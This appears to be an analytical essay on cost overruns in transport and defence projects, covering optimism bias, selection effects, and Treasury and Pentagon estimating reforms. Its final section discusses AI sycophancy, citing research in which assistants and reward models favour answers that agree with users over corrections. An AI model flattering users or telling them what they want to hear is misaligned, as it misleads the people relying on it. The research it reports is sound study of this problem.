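Roads and railways are a useful comparison because they involve no secret technology or rivalry between armed services. The best-known measurements come from Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), who compared the final construction costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. After adjusting for inflation, they found that about nine in ten projects had cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28 per cent overall, and about 45 per cent for railways, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 per cent for roads.

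The researchers also found that forecasts had not improved over 70 years, and argued that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes in that time. They concluded that promoters were deliberately understating costs, which other scholars dispute. The researchers measured the overruns, but inferred from them what the forecasters believed.

Forecasts of benefits can also be wrong. Flyvbjerg's article *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the forecast ratio of benefits to costs is often wrong by several times, especially for railways. Suppose a city expects a tram line to cost £1 billion and bring benefits worth £2 billion. If the cost rises by 45 per cent and only half the expected passengers use the line, the city pays £1.45 billion for about £1 billion of benefits. An approver who checked only the cost forecast would miss the larger error, which is in the benefits.

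Evidence about what British officials knew comes from *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, Glenting and Rønnest, 2004), a report for the Department for Transport. The Treasury had encouraged departments to collect data on optimism in their estimates, and the department hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI to help. The researchers interviewed officials, planners and consultants who had been involved in large British transport projects.

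One planner at a local transport authority said that planners often know the real cost and know that the budget is too low, but find it difficult to tell politicians, who know that a high cost reduces the chance of national funding. The planner is describing people on the buyer's side who had a better number and kept quiet about it, which overrun figures alone can't show. But this testimony comes from people who agreed to talk and is about projects in general, and it can't show how many estimates were knowingly low.

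The planner's remark also shows that the local authority stood to gain from a low estimate. It sponsored the scheme, while central government had to approve it and would pay much of the bill. A council that understates the cost of a tram line may get the line and leave the Treasury to pay some of the extra cost. The interviews are therefore much better evidence of complicity among local sponsors than in the Department for Transport, which had paid for research into how to correct the estimates.

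Martin Wachs, an American scholar of transport planning, had already heard similar stories in the United States from planners, engineers and economists who had worked on public transport projects. They told him that they had adjusted their forecasts until the numbers satisfied their superiors or clients and the project could start. As in some of Gray's interviews, the buyer's side was asking for the favourable figure. Wachs's interviews can't show how common the practice was, because he relied on what people chose to tell him. But the forecasters had little to gain by admitting this, which makes their accounts easier to believe.

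## Are low estimates deceit, honest error or a result of how projects are chosen?

The forecasters who talked to Martin Wachs admitted adjusting their numbers to satisfy their superiors, but for most overruns nobody has admitted this. The planners may have sincerely expected a lower cost. The approver may have picked the project because its estimate happened to be too low, or the sponsor may have changed the project later for good reasons. In each case the cost can grow even though nobody on the buyer's side doubted the original figure. Together, these innocent explanations account for more than one might expect, including some of the evidence that seemed to point to complicity.

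### Honest error

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a task to go better than similar tasks have gone. Planners think through the steps of their own project (the "inside view") and pay too little attention to how other projects turned out. Suppose a shipyard's schedule has 20 stages, and the manager correctly believes that each has a 95 per cent chance of finishing on time. He will probably feel confident about the whole schedule, but if the stages are independent, the chance that all 20 finish on time is 36 per cent.

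More planning can make this worse. Mortlock and Dew (2021) explain in *Behavioral Biases within Defense Acquisition* that a detailed plan gives managers a stronger feeling of control but does nothing about events nobody foresaw. They also cite research suggesting that incentives make people focus more on their plans and so become more optimistic. An officer who badly needs a low estimate may therefore come to believe it, so his motive doesn't prove he was insincere.

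Mortlock and Dew looked for such biases in three American army and joint-service efforts. One was a combat helmet that the army and Marine Corps hoped to issue in about a year. It took four years to reach full production and cost three times as much as the existing helmets. Another was the army's repeated attempt to replace its Bradley infantry vehicle. The army's requirements for one version implied a weight of 50 to 70 tons, compared with 30 for the Bradley. The army cancelled that version after four years.

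The third, the Joint Common Missile, is the hardest to explain as honest error. The army and navy planned to develop it in 48 months and buy it for $108,000 a missile. The Pentagon's independent estimators expected development to take between 74 and 144 months and each missile to cost $153,000, 42 per cent more. The Pentagon approved the services' plan in spring 2004 anyway, then cancelled the missile about six months later. Mortlock and Dew attribute the plan to the planning fallacy and over-optimism. That could explain why the services believed their own figures, but it explains less well why the Pentagon accepted them when it had the higher estimates. The services did not consider asking for more time or money, partly because their plan already matched the funding in their budgets.

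Mortlock and Dew rightly call their data circumstantial. They inferred people's beliefs from the decisions those people made, and someone who knew the figures were too low could have made the same decisions.

There is better evidence that defence officials are sincerely overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, taken during courses at defence colleges. They estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for instance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Of the statements they gave a 90 per cent chance, only 57 per cent were true. The officials had no project to sell and stood to gain only feedback on their biases.

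The mature projects in Gray's review missed, or looked likely to miss, their 90 per cent dates about as often. The match may well be a coincidence, because a quick answer to a survey question has little in common with months of work on a schedule. But officials can evidently miss that often without any reason to mislead.

Overconfidence is also different from optimism. An overconfident estimator might say that a ship will almost certainly cost between £290 million and £310 million, but the true cost could fall above or below that range. Another result from the survey is closer to optimism. Half the officials estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. The two averages should have added up to 100 per cent. Across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110 per cent, so officials tended to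 believe whichever statement they were shown. An approver usually has to judge whether a plan will work, so the same habit would favour the plan, though the survey did not test this.

Some of the officials first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. Their answers were better, but on average still slightly worse than answering "50 per cent" to every question. So a short warning helps, and a ministry that wanted sounder estimates could have tried one long ago. However, the survey's author notes that most national security organisations don't collect the data needed to discover the problem.

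Flyvbjerg, who is best known for accusing project promoters of deceit, has also produced evidence that fits honest error. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) examines 219 projects and finds that they tended to perform worse when people saw them as unique. A manager who thinks nothing like his project has been done before has no reason to look up what similar projects cost. But the projects seen as unique may really have been unusual, and performed worse because they were harder.

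### Choosing the lowest estimate

Overruns can occur even if estimates are right on average. Suppose a ministry can choose among ten projects, each of which would cost £100 million. Its estimates are unbiased, with a standard deviation of £20 million, so about two thirds of them fall between £80 million and £120 million. The ministry picks the project with the lowest estimate.

According to Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, the lowest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true cost. Here that is about £69 million (100 − 1.54 × 20). The project still costs £100 million, so it overruns by about 45 per cent even though nobody was biased. The high estimates that would have balanced the low one belong to projects that the ministry never builds.

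The size of the overrun depends on how many projects the ministry has to choose from.

| Projects to choose from | Average of the lowest estimate | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 million | none |
| 2 | £89 million | 13% |
| 3 | £83 million | 20% |
| 10 | £69 million | 45% |
| 15 | £65 million | 53% |

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. Ten identical projects are the extreme case, because only luck can make one estimate the lowest. If the true costs differ, a low estimate is partly a sign of a cheap project. With three projects that would each cost £100 million, the chosen estimate is too low by £17 million on average. If they would cost £80 million, £100 million and £120 million, the average error falls to about £11 million, and the ministry picks the cheapest project 73 per cent of the time. The original paper put this second error at less than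 half that amount, but a 2007 correction traced the difference to a mistake in the simulation. The error shrinks as the projects' true costs become less alike, but more slowly than the paper first reported.

The argument was already familiar in defence economics. In *The Winner's Curse and Cost Estimation Bias in Pioneer Projects* (1984), Quirk and Terasawa showed that even an unbiased method would produce estimates that looked too low for the projects that get built, because decision makers use the estimates to choose what to build. The effect grows with uncertainty about costs, so it should be largest for the most novel weapons. They also found that private "first of a kind" projects had overruns almost as large and as common as those on defence contracts. This makes it harder to blame overruns entirely on the way governments buy weapons, although managers in private firms may also underestimate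 costs to win money from their boards.

Flyvbjerg had written that if forecasters were making honest mistakes, their errors should be spread more evenly around zero. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) proved in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that this does not follow. The error, a project's forecast value minus its true value, can average zero over all the candidates and still average more than zero over those the government builds. This requires only that a higher forecast make a project more likely to be chosen, even if other factors also affect the decision.

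To see how large the effect might be, they took 461 road and rail schemes that had competed for places in a Swedish investment plan. They treated the recorded costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and picked the 100 schemes that then looked best. With errors of about 30 per cent, the chosen schemes overran by roughly 15 per cent on average. With errors of 50 per cent, they overran by about 30 per cent, close to the average Flyvbjerg had found for real projects.

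Selection also weakens Flyvbjerg's argument that honest forecasters would have improved over 70 years. A forecaster whose estimates are right on average across all candidate projects has no bias to correct, even if the chosen projects often overrun. But Eliasson and Fosgerau themselves chose the size of the errors, so they showed only that selection could produce overruns as large as the real ones. They accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception, and say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

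Vilkkumaa and Liesiö tried to measure how much of real cost overruns selection causes. They used 5,610 highway contracts that California awarded between 2000 and 2014, which together cost 11 per cent more than the winning bids. Only one firm had bid for 131 of them, so the state could not have picked an unusually low bid from several. They used those 131 contracts to estimate how far bids were too low in general, and applied the result to the rest. By their calculation, selection caused 67 per cent of the total overrun, a general tendency to bid low caused 24 per cent, and the remaining 9 per cent was unexplained.

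The share due to low bidding could be anywhere from nothing to 45 per cent, partly because so much depends on 131 contracts. The method also assumes that firms shade their bids equally whether or not they have rivals. If a firm bids lower because it expects competition and hopes to recover the money later, the calculation may count some of that underbidding as selection. The data concern the choice of a contractor for a road the state had already decided to build, so they are weak evidence of how a ministry chooses between a ship and a fleet of vehicles.

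### Projects that change

A project may also cost more than estimated because the project itself has changed. If the navy adds a hospital to its supply ship, the ship will cost more, but that doesn't make the original estimate wrong. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui made this objection to Flyvbjerg's work in 2018. According to Eliasson's summary of the dispute in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (2024), they stressed that planners intentionally change projects as they design them, so nobody should expect the final cost to match an early estimate.

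Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that costs should be compared with the estimate decision makers had when they decided to build. This is a good answer where approvers are concerned, because they relied on that estimate. Changes after the decision could still account for some of the cost growth. But if ships usually get extra equipment, a planner who allows nothing for it has left out a predictable cost.

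It is harder to say when the decision happened. Eliasson followed Swedish transport projects from their first appearance in the national plan until completion. Between entering the plan and being ready to start, their estimated costs rose by almost 60 per cent on average, even after he adjusted for rising construction prices. Yet for the 276 projects that finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost was only 4 per cent above the estimate at the government's formal go-ahead. The government very rarely drops a project once it is in the plan, so the real decision comes well before the formal one, when the estimate is much less accurate.

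Most of the early cost growth came from a minority of projects. Costs rose by 20 per cent or less, or fell, in half of all the projects, and the most common change was close to zero. Eliasson suggests that the early estimates reflected the most likely cost, not the average. Suppose eight projects in ten will cost £100 million and the other two will hit bad ground and cost £300 million. An honest engineer who estimates the most likely cost of each will say £100 million every time, but the average cost will be £140 million.

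Eliasson doubts that the Swedish Transport Administration had much reason to deceive anyone, because its budget does not depend on the estimates for individual projects. He is affiliated with the administration, so he knows it well but is not neutral. He thinks the towns and businesses that want a project do have an incentive to understate its cost, and that they gain bargaining power once the project is hard to cancel. A town can then demand a better station in return for its cooperation.

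Changes in scope can be innocent, or they can be planned from the start, as in the "entry-ism" that Gray described. His team adjusted for changed requirements where it could, so these changes are unlikely to explain most of the growth he measured.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Eliasson thinks it matters little whether low estimates come from optimism, deceit or selection, because the remedy in each case is to reconsider projects whose costs rise and cancel some of them. That may be enough for someone managing a transport budget, but it doesn't settle whether buyers were complicit, which depends on what they had reason to believe. Four pieces of evidence would help establish that.

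| Evidence | Honest optimism | Selection | Deliberately low estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates are higher than published ones | No | No | Yes |
| Buyers ignore higher independent estimates | Possible, if they trust their own plan more | Not explained | Yes |
| Errors grow when money is tight | Possible, if pressure increases optimism | Yes | Yes |
| Errors are larger where approvers reject more candidates | Not expected | Yes | Possible, since sponsors have more to fear |

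A gap between private and published figures is the clearest sign of deceit. The local planner who spoke to Flyvbjerg's team and the forecasters who spoke to Wachs described such gaps, which neither project selection nor honest optimism can explain.

Selection makes the winning project's estimate too low on average, so an honest independent estimate will usually be higher. In the example with ten projects, it would average £100 million against the winner's £69 million. The gap alone is no evidence that the first estimator lied, but it does give the approver a good reason to raise the figure. Gray found that some projects had more accurate estimates that did not reach the business case, and the Pentagon had the higher estimate for the Joint Common Missile. Officials may sincerely have trusted the detailed plan over the outsiders, but they were still complicit if they did not resolve the conflict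 between the estimates, because they had reason to think the figure was too low.

The larger overruns of lean years are much weaker evidence of complicity than they first seemed. McNicol attributed them to managers who lowered their estimates to win funding, but Eliasson and Fosgerau also proved that stricter selection makes overruns larger. In the example with ten projects, suppose the ministry can afford five in a good year. Their estimates average £85 million, and they overrun by about 17 per cent. If it can afford only two in a lean year, the average estimate falls to £75 million and the overrun doubles to 34 per cent, although the estimators have done nothing differently.

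Selection could also explain why McNicol's high-priority programmes had smaller overruns. If the Pentagon was going to buy a fighter at almost any price, an estimate that happened to be too low did not help it win approval, so estimates for such programmes should be about right on average. McNicol's figures fit his own explanation equally well. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how many programmes the Pentagon rejected in lean and good budget years, and how far their costs influenced the choice.

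In Britain, the ministry rarely rejected a project once it had passed Initial Gate. Selection before that point, when the services had far more good ideas than money, may explain part of the growth between the gates. It explains the further growth after Main Gate poorly, because the ministry made new estimates there and then approved almost everything. The main exception is the choice of supplier. If three firms bid honestly and the ministry took the lowest bid, that choice alone could produce an overrun, provided the ministry ended up paying for the firm's underestimate.

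The best evidence on selection would come from the projects that approvers turned down. If selection alone explains the low estimates, the estimates for rejected projects were too high on average, and those for all the candidates together were about right. If sponsors were optimistic or dishonest, the estimates for all the candidates together would be too low on average. Rejected projects have no final costs to compare with the estimates, but a ministry could pay independent estimators to price a sample of them.

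Honest optimism cannot explain the high maintenance bids that Gray heard about, and selection does not easily explain them either. Nobody was going to cancel the equipment for being too expensive to maintain, so selection should have left those estimates about right. Incentives are therefore the most likely cause.

### An honest optimist with a dishonest sponsor

Different explanations can also apply to different people in the same project. In the supply ship example, the ship will cost £450 million, but the navy has only £320 million. Suppose the navy asks ten officers to estimate the cost. All ten are honest, and their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The lowest estimate will be about £311 million on average, which fits the budget.

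The navy puts that officer in charge of the project. He believes his figure and can defend it under questioning, since he has thought hard about why this ship will be cheaper than the last three. The committee that approves the ship sees a competent, sincere officer. An investigator who later compares the officer's private notes with the published estimate will find the same number in both. But the admiral who appointed him has seen all ten estimates and knows that they average £450 million. The admiral can avoid stating a false figure himself because the officer he chose sincerely believes the convenient estimate.

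Low estimates can also arise without deliberate deceit. Eliasson presumes that optimistic people are more likely to become project managers and lobbyists. Mortlock and Dew argue that the most difficult programmes attract the most optimistic managers, because others foresee the trouble and stay away. They base this on research into entrepreneurs, and know of no study that has measured optimism among defence managers. The pressure on team leaders that Gray described would strengthen the effect. If leaders who insist on higher estimates lose influence and more optimistic ones get the next big project, the organisation will produce low estimates even if every estimator is sincere.

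In such a case, an investigator can't tell from the estimator's sincerity whether the sponsor was sincere. To find out whether the admiral was complicit, the investigator would need the other nine estimates, the names of the officers who gave them, and some record of who had read them before the appointment.

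## What happens when buyers are made to use realistic estimates?

The admiral in that example could withhold nine estimates from the committee because no rule required him to share them. Several governments have tried such rules. The British Treasury makes officials add a percentage to their estimates, the Pentagon has an independent cost office, and Norway sends its large projects to outside reviewers.

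How the buyer's staff respond to a realistic estimate is a test of whether they were complicit in the optimistic one. Officials who made an honest mistake can be expected to accept the better figure once they have it, while those who gain from a low figure can be expected to try to avoid the better one, ignore it or play it down.

If the buyer's side gains from low figures, rules aimed only at suppliers should also do little. Gray's evidence partly supports this. After Main Gate, the average cost per unit rose by 4 per cent under firm-price contracts, 13 per cent under fixed-price contracts and 36 per cent under target-cost contracts. Firm prices seem to help, even if suppliers added money for risk. But a contract binds a supplier only once the ministry has signed it, and about two thirds of the cost growth came before Main Gate.

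### Adding a percentage

The Treasury's method is based on Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002). The engineering consultancy compared the planned and actual results of 50 British public projects from the previous 20 years, each costing more than £40 million. On average, conventionally procured projects cost 47 per cent more and took 17 per cent longer to build than their business cases had estimated. The consultants called the gap "optimism bias" and blamed it on poor risk management, especially business cases that failed to define the project properly. But they measured only the overruns, so the 47 per cent could also be partly due to deceit and to choosing the lowest estimate.

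Until then, the Treasury had allowed for risk by including a margin for it in the 6 per cent annual rate at which it discounted future costs and benefits. This was a poor correction because the higher rate made distant costs look smaller, which favoured projects that put off their costs.

Under HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, an appraiser identifies the project type and starts with the upper percentage for that type, which is the average past overrun measured from the outline business case. The appraiser then reduces it to the extent that the project team has dealt with the usual causes of overruns. The lower percentage for that type is the figure to aim for by the time the buyer signs the contract.

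| Type of project | Upper addition to building cost | Lower addition |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 10% |

The Treasury's own example is a specialist hospital with an estimated cost of £100 million. Adding the full 51 per cent gives £151 million. The team then claims credit for the problems it has dealt with. Unsuitable contractors usually account for 5 per cent of the overrun on such buildings, design complexity for 3 per cent, poor information about the project for 6 per cent and the site for 1 per cent, and the team has dealt with all of these. An inadequate business case accounts for another 23 per cent, and the team has solved 40 per cent of that problem. The total reduction is:

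5 + 3 + 6 + 1 + (0.4 × 23) ≈ 24 per cent

That leaves 76 per cent of the original 51 per cent, or about 39 per cent, so the estimate becomes £139 million. Managing the risks costs a further £0.9 million.

The 40 per cent addition depends on judgement. If the team had claimed that its business case was complete, the addition would have fallen to 32 per cent and the estimate to £132 million. HM Treasury tells appraisers to have such claims independently verified, which is sensible because the people making them usually want the project approved.

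For weapons, the result depends almost entirely on that judgement. The supply ship in the earlier example, quoted at £300 million, would count as equipment. The full addition would raise the estimate to £900 million, and the lower one would raise it to £330 million. To reach the true cost of £450 million, the appraiser would have to decide that the navy had dealt with exactly three quarters of the usual problems. Even £330 million exceeds the navy's £320 million budget, so the navy would have reason to press for almost no addition.

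In principle, adding a percentage to low estimates corrects them whatever made them low. In the earlier example, where a ministry chose the lowest of ten honest estimates, adding 45 per cent to the winning £69 million would have brought it back to £100 million. But sponsors who know the percentage can lower their estimates to offset it. If a hospital's managers know that the Treasury will add 51 per cent and that any total above £120 million will be rejected, they can submit £79 million, which becomes about £119 million.

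Under HM Treasury's current rules, in *The Green Book* (2026), officials must adjust for optimism at the outset. They should base the percentage they add on their own organisation's past errors and use the general table only if they have no such evidence. This should suit weapons better if the ministry keeps good records. The Treasury also defines a central estimate as the most likely value. Eliasson's Swedish projects suggested that the most likely cost can be well below the average, so part of the addition may correct for that difference rather than for optimism.

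The original guidance dates from 2003. Many of the projects that Gray reviewed six years later had won approval before then, so his figures are not a fair test of the percentages. But the ministry was still leaving contracted costs out of its plans when it was supposed to be correcting for unforeseen ones, and the percentages could not fix that omission.

### What became of Gray's recommendations

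Gray wanted every business case to rest on independent estimates and statistical comparisons with past projects, and approvers to reject any that did not. He also wanted the ministry to enter each project in the equipment plan at its 90 per cent estimate until it reached Main Gate.

Neither rule would work well alone. The supply ship's 90 per cent estimate was £340 million, but the ship ended up costing £450 million. Choosing a figure near the top of the range doesn't help much if the whole range is too low, and someone would have needed the bills from earlier projects to see that the ship might cost that much.

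Using the 90 per cent figure for every project would also be wasteful if the estimates were sound. Suppose the ministry has 100 unrelated projects, each with a 50 per cent estimate of £100 million and a 90 per cent estimate of £130 million. If the errors follow a bell curve, most of the overruns and savings cancel out. There is then a nine-in-ten chance that the projects will together cost no more than £10.3 billion, but the ministry would have set aside £13 billion. Gray justified the 90 per cent figure by arguing that early estimates were not sound. If costs grew by 42 per cent, the average he found, the same projects would cost £14.2 billion, more than the ministry had set aside.

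Gray expected resistance, and wrote that "vested interests will not welcome these changes". To overcome it, he proposed that the equipment plan be drawn up by a committee of five that excluded the heads of the three services. The Defence Board could accept or reject the plan only as a whole, so no service chief could save a favourite project. Outside accountants would audit the plan, and the ministry's most senior civil servant would answer to Parliament for whether the country could afford it. The board that approved individual projects would also have to consider the whole programme. Gray insisted that ministers adopt these changes together, because fixing one part would only move the problem elsewhere.

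The ministry adopted some of Gray's proposals. In February 2010, it published a *Defence Strategy for Acquisition Reform*, in which it promised a defence review in every Parliament and a yearly assessment of whether the equipment plan was affordable. It rejected his most controversial idea, that a private company might run the buying organisation. The next government put Gray in charge of that organisation and revived the idea, but abandoned it in 2013 when only one bidder was left.

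The ministry made more use of its own cost specialists, and the National Audit Office began to review the equipment plan each year. But the ministry still budgeted at the 50 per cent figure and kept a central reserve for overruns. The example of the 100 projects shows that this approach can cost less than Gray's rule if the 50 per cent estimates are sound. The auditors' reviews suggested that they often weren't, since the ministry's specialists tended to expect higher costs than the project teams did.

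The ministry also changed the services' incentives. After a 2011 review by Lord Levene, it removed the three service chiefs from the Defence Board and gave each service control of its own equipment budget. In the earlier two-service example, the navy gained nothing from a low estimate if it had to cover its own overruns. Yet in the 2022 plan the Royal Navy showed a surplus because it had left out equipment it could not afford. It could still hope for more money from the Treasury, even though it could no longer count on the army's.

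Sixteen years after Gray's review, the ministry worked out its new cost baseline with the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, and the gap it exposed led to cuts and extra money. A realistic estimate had more effect once the people who controlled the budget had helped produce it.

### Independent estimates in the Pentagon

The Pentagon has had independent estimators since 1972. But *Rethinking Acquisition Reform* (Candreva, 2008) reports that RAND researchers found weapons cost an average of 46 per cent more over three decades than the Pentagon expected at Milestone B, with no improvement over time. The estimators were not necessarily at fault. For the Joint Common Missile, they gave the Pentagon a higher figure, but it approved the lower one.

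In 2009 Congress tried to strengthen the position of the Pentagon's independent cost estimators. The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act created an office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, whose director the Senate must confirm. Confirmation gives the director more standing in an argument with an admiral, but the official who approves the program still makes the decision.

It is hard to tell whether the act reduced cost growth. McNicol's data on completed programmes end in the year the act passed. In 2016 the Pentagon reported that cost growth on its major contracts had fallen to its lowest level in about 30 years. But the Pentagon had also changed how it managed contracts over the same period, and slow growth on a contract doesn't show that the estimate behind the programme was sound. The Sentinel missile started development under the new system, and its estimated cost still rose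 by tens of billions of dollars.

The evidence of how programme staff reacted is better. *What's the Hold Up?* (Farrell, 2016), a US Air War College paper by a former deputy programme manager, describes a dispute over the replacement for the JSTARS radar aircraft. The air force's cost agency expected the aircraft to be ready a year later than the programme's managers did. The approver accepted the agency's estimate, and the air force postponed the production funding by a year.

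The approver did not ignore the independent estimate here, which counts against the complicity theory. But the managers worried that they would meet their own schedule and then have to wait a year for funds. Their worry was reasonable, because a budget based on a late date can cause the delay. Nobody found out whose schedule was right, because the air force gave up on the aircraft in 2018.

Farrell's solution was for managers, estimators and contractors to work together to "influence" the estimate before the approver saw it. Contractors would offer detailed evidence that a faster schedule was possible. The estimators would learn more about the design, but from a firm that wanted the contract and a manager who wanted the aircraft. The estimators also worked for the air force, so they were already not fully independent. Farrell adds that senior officials may remove money for risk from an estimate,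 especially when budgets are tight. That fits the theory well, since the buyer's side is then lowering a figure it already has.

Much cost growth would remain even if first estimates were perfect. Farrell cites a 2008 RAND study of 35 programmes, which attributed about four times as much cost growth to later decisions about requirements, quantities and schedules as to errors in cost estimates. Low estimates for other programmes may have caused some of those decisions, as when a ministry delays a sound project to pay for an underpriced one.

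### Norway's outside checks

Norway has gone further than Britain or the United States in removing estimates from the sponsor's control. Since 2000, its government has required outside consultants to check the cost of large state projects before Parliament approves the funding. The finance ministry selects the firms that may do this work. In 2005, the government added an earlier check on whether it had chosen the right kind of project.

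Parliament usually approves a sum that has about an 85 per cent chance of being enough. The agency that builds the road or railway gets a lower target, which has about a 50 per cent chance of being enough, and needs permission to spend the rest.

Researchers at the Concept programme in Trondheim, which studies the scheme and is funded by the finance ministry, have reported that about four in five completed projects stayed within the sum Parliament approved, close to the 85 per cent that sound estimates should produce. The mature British defence projects in Gray's review did far worse against dates they were meant to have a 90 per cent chance of meeting. The comparison somewhat favours Norway, because many of its projects are roads and buildings, which are easier to price than new weapons.

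The checks seem to have had less effect on the earliest estimates. Welde and Odeck (2017) studied Norwegian road projects and found large cost increases in the planning stages, before Parliament's decision. Consultants check the cost after a road already has a place in the plan and a town is expecting it. A low estimate may have secured that place years earlier.

### Do low estimates save money?

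Candreva, who taught budgeting at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued that realistic estimates could make weapons more expensive. American officials expect to spend every dollar that Congress gives them, he reasoned, so a programme will use up a generous budget but may find savings under a tight one. He objected in particular to the Kadish panel's proposal to budget at a figure with an 80 per cent chance of being enough.

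Suppose a radar's possible costs follow a bell curve, with a 50 per cent chance of costing no more than $100 million and an 80 per cent chance of costing no more than $120 million. Its manager spends the whole budget, and more if necessary. The radar will then cost about $109 million on average with a budget of $100 million, and about $123 million with a budget of $120 million. The larger budget reduces the chance of an overrun from 50 to 20 per cent but raises the average cost.

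Candreva thought that anger about overruns also kept costs down, because managers who expected criticism would try harder to avoid it. He compared this to "target costing", in which a firm sets a deliberately ambitious cost target. One example was the US Navy's aim of building Virginia-class submarines for $2 billion each.

His argument supports the complicity theory in one respect. He believed that decision makers "considered and intentionally dismissed" the higher costs because a low figure got a programme started or kept pressure on its managers. He was defending the practice, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how deliberate it was. But he did not test whether low estimates reduce the final cost.

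His view that budgets get spent has some support. Ashton Carter, who ran Pentagon buying from 2009 to 2011, complained that staff treated the independent estimate as a floor when it should have been a ceiling. Carter's answer was for the Pentagon to budget for a programme's likely cost and give its manager a lower target, called the "should-cost".

The British Treasury takes a similar approach. Under its current guidance, officials estimate how much a project might need for remaining risks but usually don't give the project that money. Their organisation uses the estimate to set the size of its own reserves. Norway's agencies also work to a lower target than the sum Parliament approves. In the radar example, the approver would know that the bill might reach $120 million, while the manager would receive $100 million. If the manager can't draw on the reserve, the government keeps the pressure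 that Candreva valued without misleading the approver.

Gray also accepted that ambitious targets work only if there is enough spare money to cover the overruns that follow. British defence did not have that money. He found that the shortage delayed projects and squeezed spending on technology demonstrators and other work that would have reduced risk early on.

He estimated that delay cost the equivalent of 15 to 37 per cent of the yearly budget for new equipment, although part of that cost fell on other budgets. The tight budget in the radar example saved 11 per cent. Low estimates did not cause all of the delay, and the radar's figures are invented, so comparing the two gives only a rough idea of scale. But if low estimates caused most of the delay, they would have had to produce very large savings to cover its cost.

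### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Development Projects Observed* (1967) that planners' ignorance of a project's difficulties can help, an idea he called the "hiding hand". People also underestimate their own ability to solve problems, so if they saw the difficulties in advance, they would turn down projects that could have succeeded.

His best-known example was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh, built to use the bamboo growing nearby. The bamboo flowered and died soon after the mill opened. The managers found bamboo elsewhere and began researching other plants, and ended up with a more varied supply than they had planned.

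Correcting only one of two errors in a forecast can make a decision worse. Suppose planners expect a mill to cost £100 million and bring benefits of £120 million. It would actually cost £150 million, but the managers' solutions would raise the benefits to £200 million. An independent estimator who corrected only the cost would persuade the government to reject a mill worth £50 million more than it cost.

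Hirschman studied only 11 projects, all of which had been built. In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2016) tested his idea on 2,062 projects. If he was right, benefits should usually have exceeded expectations by enough to make up for the higher costs. They did so in only 22 per cent of cases. In the other 78 per cent, planners had been too optimistic about the project as a whole.

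The test may miss some of what Hirschman had in mind, such as skills that workers take with them to another factory. It also leaves out the projects that a realistic estimate would have stopped, although there is no obvious reason to think those would have done better. The result is still strong evidence against using low estimates as a general policy, because an approver cannot know in advance which projects belong to the 22 per cent.

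Hirschman's planners did not know what lay ahead, but the official in the supply ship example had the bills for three earlier ships. The difficulties were hidden only from the committee. If he believed the ship was worth £450 million, he could have given the committee that figure and argued for it.

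## Do people prefer confident and favourable answers from AI systems?

The official who kept the old bills from the committee wanted the navy to get its ship, but people who judge an AI system's answers for its developer usually have no project of their own to promote. If they still prefer optimistic answers, and the developer trains the system on their judgements, an approver may receive optimistic plans that no sponsor asked for. Experiments have found that judges mark down answers that express doubt and slightly prefer answers that agree with the user. These findings don't establish that judges also prefer low estimates of cost and risk.

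### How a preference becomes a habit

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict large amounts of text and then to imitate example answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one, which produces a record of choices called preference data. People can't judge every answer the model produces in training, so the developer uses this data to build a reward model, a second system that predicts which answer a person would choose. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

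The difference between two scores represents the chance that a judge would prefer one answer to the other:

Chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

Suppose an AI system drafts two plans for the supply ship that differ only in their cost figures, and 55 judges in 100 choose the cheaper one. The reward model should then score the cheaper plan about 0.2 points higher. But the system gets the highest score by giving the lower figure every time, not 55 per cent of the time, so a slight preference among judges can become a constant habit in the system. Real answers differ in many ways at once, which weakens the effect.

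### Answers that agree with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether judges reward sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which paid judges had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. An AI system compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the researchers worked out which features predicted the judges' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But judges also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

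The researchers then tested 266 common misconceptions. Judges without internet access chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive one that agreed with the user. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model for Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher in 45 per cent of the hardest cases. When the correction came without an explanation, the agreeing answer scored higher 95 per cent of the time. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one with the best score.

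Sponsors may also use AI systems to review their own plans. Sharma and colleagues found that five assistants praised an argument more when users said that they had written it or liked it. A plan may therefore get a more favourable review than it deserves if the sponsor mentions that it is their own.

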